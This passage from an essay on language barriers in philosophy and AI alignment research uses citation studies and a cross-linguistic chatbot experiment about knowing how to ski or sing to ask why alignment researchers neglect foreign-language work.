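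Schwitzgebel and colleagues also found that 96 per cent of the 562 editorial board members at fifteen journals worked in English-speaking countries. The exception was *Synthese*, where 13 of 31 worked elsewhere. They then examined the 100 authors born since 1900 who were most cited in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, an online reference work that surveys the literature on each topic. Only one, Jürgen Habermas, spent most of his career outside English-speaking countries and wrote mainly in another language. Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Karl Popper are probably best known for early work in other languages, but all three moved to English-speaking countries.

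Philosophers who write in other languages cite much more widely.

| Journals | Articles | Citations | Same language | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3,556 | 97% | – | 3% |
| French, German and four other European languages | 96 | 2,883 | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Chinese | 208 | 2,929 | 51% | 31% | 17% |
| Spanish | 312 | 8,421 | 20% | 44% | 36% |

The samples do not match exactly. The Chinese and Spanish articles come from five years between 1996 and 2016, and the European journals were those available in one online archive. But the gap between English and the rest is too large for these differences to explain.

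The Chinese figures also show that narrow reading is not unique to English-language philosophy. Three of the fifteen Chinese journals specialise in the history of Chinese philosophy, and 98 per cent of their citations were to works in Chinese. In the other twelve, 44 per cent of citations were to works in English and 32 per cent to works in Chinese. English-language philosophers therefore rely on works in their own language for philosophy in general, much as historians of Chinese philosophy do for their speciality.

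Authors can avoid the barrier by writing in English, but doing so may make it harder for them to work in their own language. Peters and Inarimori (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Philosophy*, describe an international survey of philosophers that they and their colleagues published the same year. Among the non-native speakers, 88 per cent said that using English extensively had made them less able to discuss philosophy in their own language. These are self-reports, not tests of ability. If they are accurate, the philosophers best placed to reach English readers are also losing some of their ability to develop ideas in another language.

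### Counting in alignment research

None of these figures measures alignment research, because Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not sample the computer science conferences and forums where alignment researchers mainly publish. The figures also do not show whether the uncited works were relevant or good, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues deliberately left open whether philosophy is worse off for ignoring them.

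The reference list of a large survey gives a rough idea of what alignment researchers cite. *AI Alignment* (2023) is a useful test because many of its authors work at Peking University and can read Chinese. Entries 11 to 349 of its list run alphabetically from A to J and, judging by their titles and places of publication, none first came out in a language other than English. Anders, Dupuy, Flusser, Günther and Ilyenkov would fall within that range, but none appears. The same entries include a psychology book from 1955, Asimov's laws of robotics and a YouTube video, so the list was not restricted to technical papers.

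This count of 339 works covers only part of one survey, and a translated work may not be recognizable from its title. The list is also too small to show whether alignment researchers are more or less insular than philosophers. In the philosophy journals, 9 of 3,402 citations of post-war works, or about 1 in 380, were to works originally written in other languages. At that rate, a list of 339 would contain about one such work on average, and none about 40% of the time.

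The count suggests that being able to read a language is not enough to make researchers cite philosophy written in it. Researchers at a Chinese university surveyed the field in English and cited English-language work, although Chinese philosophers had been writing about superintelligence for several years. They may have thought their readers could not check a Chinese source, or that the philosophers had nothing to offer on the technical questions.

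Other studies of AI safety research sort papers by country, but apparently none sorts them by language. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, defines AI safety broadly, to include much more than alignment. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 articles on AI safety were published between 2018 and 2023. About 30 per cent had authors at American organisations and 12 per cent at Chinese ones. But ETO counted only articles with English titles and abstracts, so its figures exclude any article published solely in Chinese. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has a similar limit, because it draws some of its AI safety papers from a list of mostly American or British organisations.

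### Neglect without a difference of language

Researchers can also ignore one another when they all write in English. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) studied papers from 2012 to 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes in English. Chinese papers made up 34 per cent of the sample but received only 9 per cent of the citations from American papers. American authors cited European papers more often, although the sample had about six times as many Chinese ones.

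The size of this effect is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues had to discard the 43 per cent of papers that lacked information about their authors, and these probably differed from the rest. The cited works could also be older than the papers in the sample, from a time when Chinese researchers published less. Part of the gap reflects different interests. Tracking people in video, for example, is a more active field in China.

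Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, found the same split in a much larger collection of nearly two million AI papers. American and Chinese researchers worked together and cited each other less than they would have if countries chose partners at random, given how much each country collaborates and cites. The shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021.

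Language may still contribute to these gaps, because a researcher who finds spoken English difficult makes fewer contacts at conferences. Zhao and colleagues report that a professor publicly advised students to avoid talks by Chinese authors, saying the talks would be hard to understand or poor. But the American authors could have read the papers, so language cannot be the whole explanation.

### When a correct translation misleads

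Readers may misjudge a foreign text even in translation, because matching words can stand for different concepts. In *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Linguistic Variance*, Mizumoto gave English and Japanese speakers two stories and asked whether the person in each knows how to ski or sing. In one, a person who has never skied learns how to do it from textbooks and videos. In the other, someone becomes able to sing well by artificial means, without any training. Most Japanese speakers said that the first person knows how to ski but the second doesn't know how to sing, while most English speakers said the opposite.

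Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, gave the same stories to four chatbots in 2024. They asked each question five times in separate chats, and five more times if the answers varied. The table shows how often people and chatbots answered yes.

| | Skier, in English | Skier, in Japanese | Singer, in English | Singer, in Japanese |
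|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Only Copilot's answers changed with the language, as people's do. ChatGPT and Claude gave the same answers in both languages, agreeing with most English speakers about the skier and with most Japanese speakers about the singer, so they were not simply applying the English concept everywhere.

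ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on GPT-4o, so the difference between them must come from what OpenAI and Microsoft did with the model afterwards. Mizumoto and colleagues suggest that the two companies followed different policies, though they accept that the difference could be a by-product of training for other purposes. When the researchers pointed out that Copilot had answered differently in the two languages, it treated this as a mistake, which makes a deliberate policy less likely.

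These chatbots are now old, and five answers are a small sample, but the experiment still shows a choice that developers face. They can make a model give the same answer in every language, or make it use each language as its speakers do, but in these cases they cannot do both. This choice is separate from the dispute over how many moral traditions alignment research should draw on, because two people could share all their values and still disagree about the skier.

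One could object that the translation is wrong, because if the Japanese sentence is true of the skier and the English one is false, they do not mean quite the same thing. Mizumoto and colleagues used DeepL and ChatGPT to translate such sentences into the other language and back, and the results nearly always still contained an expression for knowing how. This shows that the programs pair the expressions consistently, but not that the expressions have the same meaning. Either way, a reader who relies on the standard translation will judge the skier differently from most readers of the original.

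It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from language and how much from culture. Mizumoto and colleagues think it comes from language, because a cultural explanation would need two large effects in opposite directions. A more direct test would be to give each bilingual participant the stories in a randomly chosen language.

The same problem could affect the philosophy of machines, although the experiment tested only one concept. Ōmori's robot insists that it has a *kokoro*, and an English reader who sees the word translated as "mind" may reject a claim Ōmori did not make. The German *Sicherheit* and the Chinese *anquan* each cover both safety from accidents and security against attackers, which English-language writers on AI often treat as separate fields. A translator must choose one word or explain the difference in a note.

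### Other explanations for neglect

Language is only one possible explanation for why alignment researchers do not use a foreign argument, and each explanation predicts something different. Researchers may use different methods, find nothing in the argument that helps them build or test a system, or think the argument is weak. Analytic philosophers, who dominate English-speaking departments and favour explicit arguments, may also distrust what they call "continental" philosophy, the tradition of thinkers such as Heidegger and Derrida.

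| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Language | Researchers use a work more after its translation, and those who can read the original use it sooner |
| Different methods | Researchers also ignore English-language work that uses the same methods |
| The analytic–continental divide | Researchers use foreign analytic work but ignore continental work even in translation |
| No technical use | Researchers use any foreign result they can calculate with and ignore most other philosophy, even in English |
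| Weak arguments | Researchers read the work, answer it and then drop it |

The analytic–continental divide clearly affects philosophy journals. In 2012 Schwitzgebel found that three leading journals each published, on average, only one article a year that even mentioned Nietzsche, Heidegger, Sartre, Foucault or Derrida, though English translations of all five had been available for decades. But the divide does not explain why none of the 3,556 citations went to a work first written in Spanish. Spanish-language journals such as *Crítica* and *Análisis Filosófico* publish analytic philosophy, which the people who wrote those 93 articles would have had no stylistic reason to distrust.

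The best evidence that technical use matters comes from Kolmogorov. Alignment researchers rely on his axioms of probability, which he published in German in 1933 and which came out in English in 1950. They do not appear to use his 1961 lecture on whether automata can think, which has also been translated into English but which they cannot use in calculations.

Language still matters, and technical work may cross language barriers partly because it depends less on language. An argument about *kokoro* may lose a premise in translation, but an axiom loses almost nothing because mathematicians everywhere share most of their notation.

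A difference in methods could explain why few alignment researchers read Pereira, but this is harder to establish. His programs use logical rules, while most alignment researchers study neural networks. Yet *AI Alignment* cites several papers on machine ethics, including one from 2005 that uses a formal logic of obligation to control robots. Researchers who cite that paper have no obvious methodological reason to avoid Pereira's work, which is also in English.

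Weak arguments cannot explain why nobody replied. Günther's proof that machines cannot have a self has a serious gap, but so does Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem, and English-speaking philosophers have debated Lucas for more than sixty years. If alignment researchers had read Günther and rejected his reasoning, some of them would probably have said so in print. An argument's weakness may still explain why its few readers did not recommend it to others, but that would leave little evidence.

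### Comparing works by how they reached English

If language were the main cause of neglect, we would expect alignment researchers to have made more use of works that were available in English early. Five cases differ greatly in this respect.

| Work | Wait for an English version | Later use in English |
|---|---|---|
| Günther's logic | None, since he published it in English in 1962 | Little |
| Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence | About 2 months | Read at Oxford, with little sign of later use |
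| Maturana and Varela's book on autopoiesis | 7 years | Wide use in other fields, less in alignment |
| Lem's *Summa Technologiae* | 49 years | Little use in alignment |
| Vieira Pinto's *O conceito de tecnologia* | Apparently still untranslated | Little |

Alignment researchers have made little use of any of these works, regardless of how long they took to appear in translation. This suggests that translation alone is not enough, but it does not show that translation is unimportant. A work may need both a translation and some recognisable use before researchers take it up.

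Autopoiesis and Vieira Pinto's theory both come from South America in the early 1970s, but only autopoiesis, which was translated, found many English-speaking readers. This fits the account, although Maturana and Varela also had better contacts abroad and published decades earlier, so we cannot tell from these two cases how much of the difference was due to language.

Comparing works by a single author removes some of these differences. Writers on AI welfare cite Metzinger's English work and not his German paper of 2001, as one would expect if language matters. But they took particular interest in his 2021 paper, and by then an English version of the argument had existed for eighteen years. AI had improved in that time and more people were thinking about the welfare of machines, so the timing probably mattered too.

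A fairer test would also include foreign works that succeeded. The five works in the table were mostly neglected, and people often stop thinking of an idea as foreign once it succeeds. For example, few researchers who use probability think of it as coming from work written in German.

Researchers could use recent translations to test the effect directly. The first volume of Anders's main work came out in English in December 2025. Researchers could count its citations in the years before and after the translation and compare them with citations of similar books that remain untranslated. If only the citations of Anders rise, that would be good evidence for the language explanation.

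### Has machine translation changed the cost of reading?

Much of the evidence about citations dates from when reading a foreign book meant learning the language or waiting for a translator. A language model can now draft an English version of Vieira Pinto's 1,300 pages within hours, for a small fraction of a translator's fee. Researchers no longer need a volunteer translator like Jeffrey Ding to find out what a Chinese article argues.

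Other obstacles have shrunk less. Someone still has to know that the book exists, obtain a digital copy and have a reason to think it worth reading. Others cannot cite a machine translation that exists only on one researcher's computer, and copyright may prevent anyone from publishing it. Readers who do not know the language have trouble telling whether an odd sentence is the philosopher's idea or the program's mistake. If the experiment with the skier is a guide, they may be misled even by a correct translation.

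Cheap translation would therefore help most with works that researchers already have a reason to seek out. It would help less with the work of Vieira Pinto, whom most of them have never heard of, unless they also used AI systems to search foreign literature for arguments on a given question. Such a search could find a relevant chapter in a book with an unpromising title, although the system would have to recognise an argument made in unfamiliar terms.

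Nobody appears to have measured whether citations have changed as a result. Repeating Schwitzgebel and colleagues' count of articles from 2016 with the same twelve journals in 2026 would show whether philosophers now cite more recent work from other languages. Other things may also have changed in those ten years, so the comparison should distinguish between languages. Many English-speaking philosophers could already read some French or German, but few could read Chinese or Japanese. If machine translation is responsible for an increase, citations of Chinese and Japanese work should have grown the most.
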